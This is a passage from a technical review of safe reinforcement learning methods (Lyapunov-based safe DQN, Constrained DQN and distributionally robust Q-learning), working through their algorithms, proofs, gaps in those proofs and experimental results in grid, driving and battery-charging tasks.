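The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. With one cost constraint, there is always a solution that mixes at most two actions. Unlike a greedy agent, this agent can randomize, so the delivery robot with a budget of 0.5 can now follow its best policy.

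### What the exact algorithms guarantee

Chow and colleagues first give two algorithms for finite problems with known transition probabilities. In safe policy iteration, the agent evaluates its current policy, computes $L$ with that policy as the baseline, solves the linear program in every state, and repeats with the resulting policy as the new baseline. They prove that if the first policy is within the budget, all later ones are too. The current policy always satisfies the constraints computed from it, so the linear program always has a solution and the expected return never falls. The policies also converge if the optimisation problems include extra terms that make their solutions unique.

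Safe value iteration updates $Q$ directly, using the best feasible distribution at the next state. Chow and colleagues prove that it preserves feasibility and converges, but not that each policy is at least as good as the last.

Neither algorithm is certain to find the best policy, as the 7.5 in the example shows. There is a separate optimality theorem, but it requires the baseline to be very close to an optimal policy already. If episodes last up to $\bar{T}$ steps and each step costs at most 1, the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions may differ in any state by a total variation distance of at most

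$$\frac{d_0 - D_B(s_0)}{2\,\bar{T}^2}$$

This is 0.00006 for a budget of 5, a baseline with zero constraint cost and a limit of 200 steps. The two policies must then be practically identical, and checking the condition requires estimating the distance to the unknown optimum. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) also object to this requirement, especially for an agent that starts from a random policy.

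### The safe DQN algorithm

Safe DQN replaces the exact quantities with neural networks. One network estimates reward, $Q(s,a)$, another estimates constraint cost, $D(s,a)$, and a third estimates the number of steps left, $T(s,a)$. A fourth network holds the policy $\pi_k$, which also serves as the baseline. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts by sampling from $\pi_k$ and stores its experience in a replay buffer.
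2. It estimates $\epsilon$ from the values of $D$ and $T$ in the starting state, and sets $L(s,a) = D(s,a) + \epsilon\,T(s,a)$.
3. For each next state $s'$ in a random batch, it solves the linear program. The solution is a distribution $\pi'(\cdot \mid s')$.
4. It moves the three value networks towards their update targets.
5. It trains the policy network to reproduce the distributions from step 3.

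The update targets are

$$y_D = c + \sum_{a'} \pi_k(a' \mid s')\,D(s',a')$$

$$y_T = 1 + \sum_{a'} \pi_k(a' \mid s')\,T(s',a')$$

$$y_Q = r + \sum_{a'} \pi'(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

The first two describe the current policy, while the third uses the improved one. The constraint thus affects both the reward target and the agent's behavior. The agent explores only through the randomness of $\pi_k$.

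Step 5, called distillation, trains the policy network to match the linear program's solutions. This is needed because the linear program gives probabilities only for the states in the batch, and the agent also needs a policy for states it has not seen. The network learns by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from its output to those solutions.

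Chow and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for solving the linear program. Adding a small bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, makes the solution proportional to $\exp\big((Q(s,a) - \lambda(s)\,L(s,a))/\tau\big)$. Here $\lambda(s)$ works like a Lagrange multiplier, but the agent recalculates it for each state by binary search, so it does not have to exceed the cost budget to learn the right value.

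*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) has a baseline called SafeDQN, which is a different method from the Lyapunov-based safe DQN. It uses Lagrange multipliers and no Lyapunov function.

### The grid experiment

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts near one corner and must reach a randomly placed goal on the far side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent slips to a random neighboring cell. Obstacles fill 30 per cent of the grid in the standard setting. The agent can drive through them, but each time it does, it incurs a constraint cost of 1.

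In the first set of tests, the algorithms had access to the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost. The budget was 5, and the share of obstacles ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and achieved good returns throughout. Safe value iteration also stayed within the budget, but its returns fell as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most settings but exceeded the budget on dense grids.

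More cautious methods stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the starting policy. One of them limits the expected cost of each step to the budget divided by the maximum episode length, or 5/200 = 0.025. An agent with obstacles in three of the four neighboring cells exceeds this limit even if it heads for the free cell, because it has a 0.0375 chance of slipping into an obstacle. The Lyapunov test instead compares the agent with the baseline, which faces the same risk in that cell.

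An exact linear program for the whole problem finds the best policy but becomes slow on large grids. On a 60-by-60 grid, it took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds, with 60 iterations of about 25 seconds each.

In the learning tests, the agents had no access to the transition probabilities. Their input was either their own position or an image of the whole map, and their cost budget was 1 or 5. Chow and colleagues compared safe DQN with ordinary DQN and with Lagrangian agents whose multipliers they had tuned by extensive grid search. They also tested safe DPI, a variant in which $Q$ estimates the return of the current policy instead of the improved one.

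Both safe methods learned to reach the goal within the budget, and in some settings their returns were similar to the unconstrained agents'. Once they found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and were more likely to exceed the budget during training. Learning the multiplier by gradient ascent gave similar or worse results. The reported costs are averages over 20 trials, so they show whether a method met the budget on average but not how often single episodes exceeded it.

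### Why the proofs do not cover the networks

The feasibility proof needs exact values of $D$ and $T$, a policy that passes the test in every state, and a safe policy at the start. Safe DQN satisfies none of these conditions exactly.

An error in the baseline's estimated cost at the starting state changes the allowance $\epsilon$ in every state. Suppose the baseline's true cost is 4, the budget is 5 and an episode takes 50 steps. The correct $\epsilon$ is 0.02. If the network estimates the baseline's cost at 3, $\epsilon$ doubles to 0.04, and even with no other errors the test guarantees only that the cost is at most 4 + 50 × 0.04 = 6.

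Distillation adds its own errors. Suppose the linear program rules out an action that leads into an obstacle, but the policy network still gives such an action a probability of 1 per cent at each step. The expected cost over a 100-step training episode is then 1, which uses up the smaller budget.

The agents in the learning tests also started from a randomized baseline, which Chow and colleagues chose to make the task harder. If this baseline exceeds the budget, $\epsilon$ is negative, and the new policy must improve on the baseline by a fixed amount in every state. Such a policy would be safe, but it may not exist. In a state where all actions have the same $L$-value, no distribution over actions meets this requirement. The pseudocode assumes a feasible start and has no fallback for this case. The finding that policies remained safe once they became safe is therefore an observation about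 these runs, and it doesn't cover the period before the first safe policy.

When the model is known, the agent can easily obtain a safe baseline by calculating the policy with the lowest constraint cost. When the model is unknown, an engineer may be able to supply a simple controller instead.

Satija and colleagues compared their method with the Lyapunov approach on a 12 by 12 grid, starting from random policies. Their method adds an estimate of the cost so far to the expected future cost, and requires successive policies to be close to each other instead of requiring the baseline to be close to the optimum. It kept to the budget better than the Lyapunov method but earned less return, and it too exceeded the budget early in training.

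### Continuous actions and uncertainty

The linear program needs a finite list of actions, which rules out tasks such as steering by a continuous angle. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapted the test to neural network policies trained by gradient steps. One version restricts the change in the network's parameters. The other passes each proposed action through a safety layer, which replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies a linear approximation of the test.

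With a discount factor $\gamma$ in place of a finite episode, the auxiliary cost becomes

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,\big(d_0 - D_B(s_0)\big)$$

The discounted number of future steps is then the same for every action, so the step count drops out of the comparison. If the policies are also deterministic, the test reduces to a feasible action set with a different limit in each state:

$$F(s) = \{\,a : D_B(s,a) \le D_B(s,\pi_B(s)) + \epsilon\,\}$$

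In simulated locomotion tasks, these methods quickly brought the constraint cost below its limit, while the Lagrangian method hovered around it. In robot navigation, where the constraint limited the total energy of collisions, every algorithm finished training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the networks and partly to an overly strict limit. They still tested one trained policy on a real robot, which travelled 500 meters through an office and avoided fixed obstacles and people.

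The 2019 methods also have a recovery rule. When a policy exceeds the budget, the agent stops pursuing reward and reduces cost until the policy is safe again. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) suspected that this rule accounted for most of the methods' safety. They re-implemented the safety-layer method, compared it with an agent that had the recovery rule but no Lyapunov test, and concluded that the recovery rule was enough to explain the results.

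Their figures support a weaker conclusion. On the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, an average of 49 per cent of the policies during training were unsafe with the Lyapunov method, compared with 68 per cent with the recovery rule alone. The test helped, but about half the policies still broke a constraint that they should satisfy in theory. Sikchi and colleagues reduced the share to about 6 per cent by adding a penalty that grows without limit as an action approaches the edge of the feasible set. They also started from policies trained only to be safe.

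Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, tested safe DQN again on grids, both with fixed obstacles and with moving ones that the agent could see only when they were close. In both cases, safe DQN became safe only at the end of training. They added a memory of past observations and a group of networks that predict the probability of a violation. Disagreement among the networks indicates how uncertain the prediction is, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest weighted sum of predicted risk and uncertainty.

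Jeddi and colleagues report that their agent met the budget from the first episodes without a safe baseline. The new networks alone can hardly explain this, because they had almost no violations to learn from so early in training. The published weight on uncertainty is −2,000. Because the agent minimizes the sum, this negative weight favors actions with uncertain risks. That may help exploration, but it is the opposite of the risk aversion the method is meant to provide.

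## Restricting actions inside the Q-update (2020)

Constrained DQN is a deep Q-learning method in which the agent uses its feasible action set both to choose actions and to compute the update target for reward. Unlike safe DQN, it works with a list of allowed actions in each state, so it needs neither a linear program nor a safe baseline policy. Two-phase Q-learning already had a restricted reward target in 2015. Kalweit and colleagues added a small example of what goes wrong without one and tested the idea with neural networks on a driving task.

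### Why filtering the final choice is not enough

A simpler method is to train an ordinary DQN and remove unsafe actions only when the agent acts. Earlier work on automated lane changes did this.

In the example of Kalweit and colleagues, the agent moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$, where it chooses between an upper and a lower route. The upper route leads through $s_2$ to $s_4$, where the agent chooses again. Action $a$ takes it through the unsafe state $s_6$ to a reward of 3, and action $b$ takes it through the safe state $s_7$ to a reward of 1. The lower route has no further choices and ends with a reward of 2. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting. Once learning has settled, the two kinds of target give these values:

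| Choice | $Q$ with the ordinary target | $Q$ with the restricted target |
|---|---|---|
| At $s_4$: $a$, into the unsafe state | 3 | 3 |
| At $s_4$: $b$, the safe branch | 1 | 1 |
| At $s_2$: continue to $s_4$ | 3 | 1 |
| At $s_1$: upper route | 3 | 1 |
| At $s_1$: lower route | 2 | 2 |

With the ordinary target, the move from $s_2$ has a value of 3, taken from the better action at $s_4$. That value passes back to $s_1$, where it is higher than the lower route's 2, so the agent goes up, enters the unsafe state and earns 3.

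A filter added to this trained agent removes nothing at $s_1$, because neither route is unsafe in itself, so the agent still goes up to get the reward of 3. At $s_4$ the filter removes $a$, leaving only $b$, and the agent earns 1. A test based on the lowest achievable cost, as in two-phase Q-learning, would also let the agent go up, since the agent can still avoid $s_6$ by taking $b$. The loss can be much larger. If the safe branch ended in a reward of −100, the filtered agent would earn −100, because it goes up for the 3, which doesn't depend on that branch.

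With the restricted target, the maximum at $s_4$ is taken over $b$ alone, so the move from $s_2$ is worth 1, and so is the upper route at $s_1$. The agent takes the lower route and earns 2, the best return available without entering $s_6$.

The entry for $a$ at $s_4$ is still 3. The restriction stops this value from passing back to earlier states but doesn't lower it, so the agent needs the filter after training as well.

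### The algorithm and its multi-step constraints

Constrained DQN trains on batches of transitions from a replay buffer. In each training step, the agent

1. computes the feasible set $F(s')$ for every next state in the batch,
2. sets the reward target to $r + \gamma \max_{b \in F(s')} Q(s',b;\theta^-)$,
3. moves $Q$ towards these targets, and the target network a small distance towards $Q$,
4. updates its predictions of constraint cost.

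When it acts, it takes the action with the highest $Q$-value in $F(s)$.

A single-step constraint limits the immediate cost, which the agent can check for each action without learning. A multi-step constraint requires predicting future costs, so Kalweit and colleagues use a constraint Q-function, $D_H(s,a)$. It gives the expected total cost over $H$ steps, starting with the current one, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy.

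The agent learns one such function for each horizon from 1 to $H$. The update targets are

$$y_1 = c, \qquad y_h = c + D_{h-1}(s', a^*) \quad \text{for } h > 1$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest $Q$-value in $F(s')$. Suppose each lane change costs 1, and the agent changes lanes now, keeps its lane for one step and then changes again. For the first action, $D_1$ is 1, $D_2$ is 1 + 0 = 1, and $D_3$ is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

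Because the sum ends after $H$ steps, it needs no discount factor, and the limit is a plain count. With 2-second steps, $D_5 \le 2$ means at most two lane changes in 10 seconds. A discounted sum can't express this limit directly. At a discount factor of 0.8, a lane change counts as 1 now, 0.41 in four steps and 0.11 in ten. Two changes within the 10 seconds can therefore add up to only 1.41, while changes well after the 10 seconds still count.

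The test covers only future lane changes, but the agent does not have to remember earlier ones because it tested each 10-second window at the step when that window began. This holds only if predictions are exact, the policy is settled and traffic is predictable. When traffic is random, $D_5$ is an average, so an action that leads to four lane changes half the time and to none otherwise has a $D_5$ of 2 and passes.

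The definitions are also circular, which two-phase Q-learning avoided: $D_H$ depends on the policy, and the policy depends on $D_H$ through the feasible set.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Kalweit and colleagues state a theorem about constrained policy iteration, an exact version of the method for problems with known transition probabilities. In round $k$, the algorithm evaluates the current policy $\pi_k$. It then finds $F_k(s)$, the set of actions that lead to no constraint violation within $H$ steps if the agent follows $\pi_k$ afterwards. The next policy takes the best action in $F_k(s)$. According to the theorem, the policies converge to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints.

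The proof tries to show that the value of the policy never falls from one round to the next. Its first step is

$$V_k(s) \le \max_{a \in F_k(s)} Q_k(s,a)$$

where $V_k(s)$ is the expected return of $\pi_k$ from state $s$. This holds if the policy's own action, $\pi_k(s)$, is in $F_k(s)$, because the maximum then includes it. Otherwise it can fail. A policy that takes $a$ at $s_4$ in the example has a value of 3 there, but the only action in the feasible set is worth 1.

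Kalweit and colleagues note that the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ always lies in $F_k$. But the next round requires it to lie in $F_{k+1}$, which depends on the new policy itself.

This causes little difficulty with single-step constraints, because each state then has a fixed list of allowed actions. If no list is empty and the first policy obeys them all, every later policy does too, and the algorithm is ordinary policy iteration on a problem with fewer actions. The theorem is correct in this case. The convergence proof of Watkins and Dayan also carries over to the tabular Q-learning version, where the agent has to try each allowed action infinitely often but not the others. If the first policy violates a constraint, $F_0(s)$ may be empty in states that lead to the violation, and the algorithm has no fallback.

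Multi-step constraints with a positive limit are different, as the two-decision problem from the earlier sections shows. Playing safe earns 1, while a risk costs 1 and earns 8 at the first decision or 5 at the second. Let the limit be a cost of 1 over two steps, and start with the policy that always plays safe:

- Each risky action passes, because the test assumes that the agent will play safe at the other decision. The next policy takes both risks. It earns 13 at a cost of 2, which is twice the limit.
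- Under that policy, the first risk has a predicted cost of 2 and fails. The next policy plays safe and then takes the second risk, for a total of 6.
- The first risk still fails, since the policy still takes the second one. The algorithm stops here.

The algorithm started with a safe policy that earns 2, moved to an unsafe one that earns 13, and settled on a safe one that earns 6, although the best policy within the limit earns 9. The theorem is false for constraints of this kind, including the limit of two lane changes in 10 seconds. Kalweit and colleagues left the theory of the sampled version to future work, so Constrained DQN has no guarantee with neural networks.

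### Fewer samples in tree problems

The first experiment extends the small example by varying the number of unsafe branches from 1 to 10. Each unsafe branch has a higher return than the best safe route. With 10 branches, the unsafe returns range from 3 to 12. The safe returns are still 1 on the upper route and 2 on the lower one.

Kalweit and colleagues compared tabular constrained Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning under a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Both methods find the best route, but the constrained agent needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten.

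Much of this difference arises because the constrained agent has the list of unsafe states from the start, while the penalised agent has to enter an unsafe state to find out that it is unsafe. Each extra branch adds one more such discovery. The result shows the benefit of using known rules directly, which is also how Kalweit and colleagues interpret it. It doesn't show how the method performs when the agent must learn the rules.

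### Lane changes in simulation

The main experiment takes place in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent drives on a motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles and can keep its lane, move left or move right. A separate controller handles acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The reward is 1 at the desired speed and falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and desired speeds. With a desired speed of 30 meters per second, a car driving at 24 receives 0.8.

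The agent must satisfy three constraints:

- **Safety.** A planner predicts whether a lane change would leave enough distance to other cars, and the agent may not leave the road.
- **Keeping right.** The agent must move right if it could drive at its desired speed for 10 seconds in both its own lane and the one to the right before catching up with another car. It may not move left when its own lane and the left one are both clear in this sense.
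- **Comfort.** The agent may make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds, or $D_5 \le 2$.

The agent learns to predict only the comfort cost, which is unrelated to collisions. Hand-written rules determine the other two constraints from the current traffic, so the experiment tests planning around known safety rules.

Kalweit and colleagues considered it infeasible to train such a system through live interaction because it would have to carry out so many actions. Instead, they collected 500,000 transitions with a controller that changed lanes at random, and trained every method on this batch for 2.5 million gradient steps, with 10 training runs per method. Because Constrained DQN never explored, the results don't show how many constraints it would break while gathering its own data, when its cost predictions are still poor.

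Kalweit and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first was an ordinary DQN with a filter on the final choice of action. The second subtracted weighted penalties from the reward. The third added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the $Q$-values of forbidden actions towards zero. For each of the two penalty methods, they tried 50 weight settings, training each for half the usual number of steps, and kept the one with the fewest violations among those that still changed lanes at all.

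The outcomes were:

| Method | Speed | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DQN | high, with the lowest variance | all satisfied, according to the agent's own predictions |
| Filter on the final choice | poor, the worst result overall | no lane changes in any of the 10 runs |
| Reward penalty | inconsistent between runs | slow driving or many violations |
| Loss penalty | inconsistent between runs | slow driving or many violations |

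In an earlier version of the same paper, *Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) counted the lane changes the agent actually made, in addition to using its own predictions. The agent exceeded the comfort limit in 3.1 per cent of its decisions on average, from 4.3 per cent with 40 vehicles down to 1.8 per cent with 80, where the safety rule blocks more lane changes. They call this negligible, which it may be for passenger comfort, but the same error rate in a learned collision constraint would not be. The later version omits these figures and states that the agent satisfied all constraints at every step.

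Safety violations don't distinguish the methods, because the penalty agents also had the safety filter and committed none. The reward penalty also didn't match the constraints. It penalised every lane change, including the two that the comfort limit allows, and every step outside the right-hand lane, even during legitimate overtaking. This mismatch may partly explain the penalty agents' poor performance. Penalising only the steps that break a constraint would have made the comparison closer.

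The filtered agent's failure is harder to interpret. Based on the small example, such an agent should choose a poor route, but this one never changed lanes. The keep-right rule alone should have moved it to the right whenever the road was clear. Kalweit and colleagues do not explain this, but the comfort test is one possible cause. An agent trained only for speed may favor constant lane changes, and if the cost predictions were based on that unfiltered policy, the test could have ruled out every lane change.

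The fixed batch may have put the filtered agent at a further disadvantage. The random controller obeyed the safety rule, so the batch has no examples of unsafe lane changes. An ordinary DQN target still takes its maximum over all three actions, so it can include values for unsafe lane changes that the network has extrapolated without data. If an estimate is too high, the error spreads to earlier states. The restricted target leaves these actions out. As Kalweit and colleagues mention in their related work, batch-constrained reinforcement learning restricts actions for the same reason, without a safety rule. Kalweit and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the benefit of avoiding these errors from the benefit shown in the small example.

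### Training on recorded traffic

A method that learns from a fixed batch can also learn from recordings of human drivers. HighD is an open data set with 147 hours of German motorway traffic, filmed from above. Kalweit and colleagues extracted the 5 seconds before and after each lane change and divided them into 2-second steps. This gave about 20,000 transitions, 4 per cent as many as in the simulated batch, with about 5,000 lane changes.

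They then tested the resulting agent in SUMO. It performed as well as the agent trained in simulation with 20 to 40 vehicles, but their performance differed more with 50 or more. It also did better than the filtered DQN trained in simulation, but that agent never changed lanes, so it was easy to outperform.

Some transfer from real traffic to the simulator is an achievement with so little data, because the cars in SUMO do not behave exactly like human drivers. A real vehicle presents the opposite problem, and nobody tested the agent on one. The selection of the data also matters, because one transition in four is a lane change and the long stretches in which drivers stayed in their lane are missing. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) extends constrained Q-learning to cases where the agent has only demonstrations and no reward function.

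### Tests by other researchers

The restricted target has become a standard part of Q-learning with forbidden actions. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same rule for DQN in obstacle avoidance, where the agent explores within the allowed set and computes the target using only allowed actions. Few studies have directly tested whether restricting the target helps.

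The closest independent application is also about motorway driving. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) gave their agent a choice of maneuvers, such as changing lanes or speeding up by 2 meters per second, some of which last several seconds. A braking rule determines which maneuvers are available by requiring that a car can always stop without hitting the one ahead. If both cars can brake at 5 meters per second squared, a car at 30 meters per second needs 90 meters to stop and a car ahead at 25 meters per second needs 62.5, so the gap must be at least 27.5 meters plus a fixed safety distance. An emergency maneuver, which brakes and holds the lane, is always available, so the feasible set is never empty.

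This agent did explore, drawing its random maneuvers from the available set, and it used the restricted target of Constrained DQN. De Cooman and Suykens trained 10 policies for each of four designs and report no crashes in training or evaluation. The design that combined a continuous choice of speed with a list of lane maneuvers earned the most reward and varied least between runs.

The absence of crashes is stronger evidence for the braking rule than for the restricted target, because one of the four designs did not use Constrained DQN and also had no crashes. That design chose continuous actions within bounds from the same rule. De Cooman and Suykens repeat the argument that the target needs the restriction, but they did not train an agent without it. As in the experiments of Kalweit and colleagues, people wrote the safety rule, and all driving was simulated.

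Constrained DQN performed poorly in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Strategies in the Card Game Gin Rummy* (Van Wijk, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that used constraints as strategic advice. Players of Gin Rummy try to arrange their cards in sets and runs, and the constraints forbade discards that left clearly more unmatched cards than the alternatives. An ordinary DQN reached an average reward of about 0.4 against a random opponent, but all versions of Constrained DQN stayed below zero. Agents with a reward penalty of 2 for each forbidden move passed 0.4 within 500 games, while the ordinary DQN needed thousands. In a tournament of 10,000 games per pairing, Constrained DQN beat the penalty agent in only 10.9 per cent of games.

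The tournament figures suggest a fault in the implementation. Between 15 and 19 per cent of the constrained agent's moves broke the constraints, not far below the random player's 19 to 20 per cent. An agent that chooses only from its feasible set should never make such a move. The filter may have been off during the tournament. That would explain many of the violations, because the restricted target does not lower the values of forbidden actions, and a network trained with it can rate them highly. But it would not explain the poor results during training, and van Wijk found no better settings. The thesis is weak evidence against the algorithm, though it does show that a penalty can work very well when violations during training are harmless.

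*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a larger benchmark, also found that an alternative performed better. It compared ways of enforcing safety rules that engineers had verified in advance. With action masking, the agent can choose only verified actions, and a masked DQN has the same restricted target as Constrained DQN. With action replacement, the agent can propose any action, and a safety check replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions. On an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all methods stayed safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved the results further.

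Replacement acts after the agent has chosen, like the filter that failed in the small example, but the training data differ. In one variant that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the check is active during training, and the agent records each outcome under the action it proposed. At $s_4$, an agent that proposes $a$ gets the outcome of $b$, so it learns that $a$ is worth 1. The upper route is then worth 1 at $s_1$, so the agent takes the lower route for a return of 2. This variant uses an ordinary update target, but it needs a working safety check while the agent gathers data. Transitions recorded without one, like those from HighD, do not contain the substituted outcomes.

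The benchmark results do not show that replacement is better than Constrained DQN in general. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own form of masking, which approximates the set of safe actions with a box centered on the full range of actions and can exclude many safe ones. Neither benchmark task resembles motorway driving, where a forbidden action several steps ahead can change which lane is best now.

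## Safety margins from the errors of the cost model (2020)

Distributionally robust Q-learning (DrQ) is a deep Q-learning method in which the agent keeps a safety margin between itself and the limits of its constraints. The size of the margin depends on how far off the agent's cost predictions have been. The agent counts a step into the margin as a violation, so it can learn from artificial violations before real ones occur. As the predictions improve, the margin shrinks and the agent can operate closer to the real limit.

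Kandel and Moura built DrQ on two-phase Q-learning. They kept the separate estimates for reward and cost but replaced the tables with neural networks. They took the idea of a shrinking safety margin from model-predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead with a model of the system and stays further from the system's limits while the model is uncertain. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

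### A cost that begins before the limit

In Kandel and Moura's main example, the agent charges a battery whose voltage $V$ must not exceed 3.6 volts. They write each constraint in the form $g(s,a) \le 0$, so here $g = V - 3.6$. With a margin $q$, the immediate constraint cost is

$$c = \max\{0,\; g(s,a) + q\}$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the cost starts at 3.5 volts. A step at 3.55 volts costs 0.05 even though it breaks no real rule. The update target for the constraint Q-function is

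$$y_D = c + \min_{b \in F(s')} D(s',b)$$

As in phase one of two-phase Q-learning, $D$ is calculated for the most cautious continuation, so it does not depend on $Q$. An action is feasible if $D(s,a) \le 0$ for every constraint. The agent takes only feasible actions, whether exploring or acting greedily, and computes the target for $Q$ over feasible actions only.

During a real violation, $g$ is positive, so the tightened cost of that step is more than $q$. If an action makes a real violation unavoidable, its true total cost is therefore also more than $q$, and the action can pass the test only if the network underestimates that cost by more than $q$. A margin larger than the network's worst underestimate would rule out all such actions.

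### Chance constraints and ambiguity sets

Nobody knows the worst underestimate in advance, so DrQ aims for a margin that is large enough most of the time. A chance constraint is one that must hold with at least a stated probability. With $R$ for the error in the predicted cost and $\eta$ for the permitted risk, Kandel and Moura start from

$$\Pr\big[D(s,a) + R \le 0\big] \ge 1 - \eta$$

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) applies chance constraints to whole trajectories, limiting the probability that an episode has a high total cost. Kandel and Moura's constraint is weaker because it covers only the error of a single prediction. At a permitted risk of 2 per cent per prediction, the probability of at least one error beyond the margin in 140 independent predictions would be 94 per cent.

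The distribution of $R$ is also unknown. The agent has a sample of past errors, which it can treat as equally likely, but the true distribution may include larger ones. DrQ therefore requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution that is close enough to the sample.

"Close" here means a small Wasserstein distance. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) describes this distance as the lowest cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times how far it moves. For example, moving 2 per cent of the probability by 0.5 has a cost of 0.01. The ambiguity set contains all distributions within a chosen radius $\rho$ of the sample distribution. If $\rho$ is zero, the set contains only the sample distribution. A larger radius makes the agent more cautious.

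### How large the radius is

Kandel and Moura take the radius from Zhao and Guan's *Data-Driven Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Metric*, a working paper:

$$\rho = w\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled errors, $w$ is the width of the range that contains all possible errors (the support), and $\beta$ is the desired confidence that the true distribution lies in the set. In the first battery study, $w$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.98, so the radius is 0.056 with 100 samples and 0.018 with 1,000. Halving the radius takes four times as much data.

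The formula requires independent samples from one fixed distribution. In the published version of the paper, Zhao and Guan (2018) replaced it with a more general bound, which does not give a usable number by itself because it contains two unspecified constants.

### From the radius to the margin

The remaining calculation comes from research on electricity grids with uncertain wind and solar power. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, first standardise the errors by subtracting their mean $\mu$ and dividing by their standard deviation $s_R$. They then look for the smallest bound $\sigma$ that a standardised error exceeds, in either direction, with probability at most $\eta$ under every distribution in the ambiguity set. For a given $\sigma$, the highest such probability is

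$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; 1 - \lambda\max(0,\,\sigma - |\vartheta_j|)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\vartheta_j$ are the standardised errors. A computer can find $\sigma$ quickly by repeated bisection. Converting back to the original units gives the margin:

$$q = s_R\,\sigma + \mu$$

A simple rule follows from the transport cost. Suppose $\sigma$ exceeds the largest sampled error by a gap $h$. To exceed $\sigma$ with probability $\eta$, a distribution must have at least that much probability moved across the gap, which costs at least $\eta h$. The ambiguity set allows a total cost of only $\rho$, so a gap of

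$$h = \frac{\rho}{\eta}$$

is always enough. The formula above gives the same answer with $\lambda = \eta/\rho$, because every term in the sum is then zero and the first term equals $\eta$. With 1,000 samples and a permitted risk of 2 per cent, the gap is 0.0177/0.02, or about 0.88. With 100 samples it is 2.8.

The full gap is needed only when the largest 2 per cent of the errors are all the same size. Otherwise, a bound above all the samples must exceed the average of the largest 2 per cent by 0.88. If the 20 largest of 1,000 errors average 2.5 and the largest is 3, then $\sigma$ is 3.38. With a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 volts, the margin is 0.068 volts, and the agent treats 3.532 volts as its limit.

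### Volts and standard deviations

The gap of 0.88 is in standard deviations, because the calculation uses standardised errors. The width $w$ should then be in standard deviations too, but Kandel and Moura enter 0.2 volts. The value 0.2 cannot be a correct width in standard deviations either, because a standard deviation is never more than half the width of the support, so the support of a standardised error is at least 2 wide.

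Duan and colleagues assumed a support of ten standard deviations on either side, or a width of 20. With that width, the radius for 1,000 samples is 1.77 and the gap is 88 standard deviations, far outside the support. If the largest 2 per cent of the errors again average 2.5 standard deviations, the bound would stay at its maximum of ten until the agent had about 139,000 samples. A full run of the first battery study produces 3,500. Duan and colleagues found the radius formula "overly conservative" in their tests and replaced the width with a smaller constant estimated from the data. Kandel and Moura adopted the rest of the calculation but kept the original formula.

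On the published numbers, DrQ's margin is moderate because its radius is too small for the stated 98 per cent confidence. The margin may still be sensible, since it grows with the spread of the errors and shrinks as the predictions stabilise.

### One episode of DrQ

In the first episode, the agent uses ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration with untrained networks, so it acts roughly at random. It stores the value of $g$ at each step instead of the cost, because the cost changes whenever $q$ does. After the episode, it sets $q$ to a starting value, calculates the costs, fits $D$ and then $Q$, and records the TD errors of $D$ as the sample of $R$.

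From the second episode on, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent lists the actions with $D(s,a) \le 0$ for every constraint.
2. If the list is empty, it falls back on the action with the smallest predicted constraint cost.
3. It recalculates $q$ from the latest TD errors.
4. With probability 0.2 it takes a random action from the list, and otherwise the one with the highest $Q$-value.
5. It stores the outcome, recalculates the stored costs with the new $q$, and refits $D$ and $Q$.

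In Kandel and Moura's worked example, the agent refits the networks only at the end of each episode.

The starting margin in the first battery study is 0.2 volts, which puts the tightened limit at 3.4 volts. A stored step at 3.5 volts then has a cost of 0.1. If the TD errors later have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 volts, and $\sigma$ is 3, the margin falls to 0.09 volts and the limit rises to 3.51, so the same step has a cost of zero. In this battery model, each extra ampere immediately raises the voltage by 0.01 volts, so the smaller margin lets the agent charge with 11 more amperes, out of a maximum of 46.

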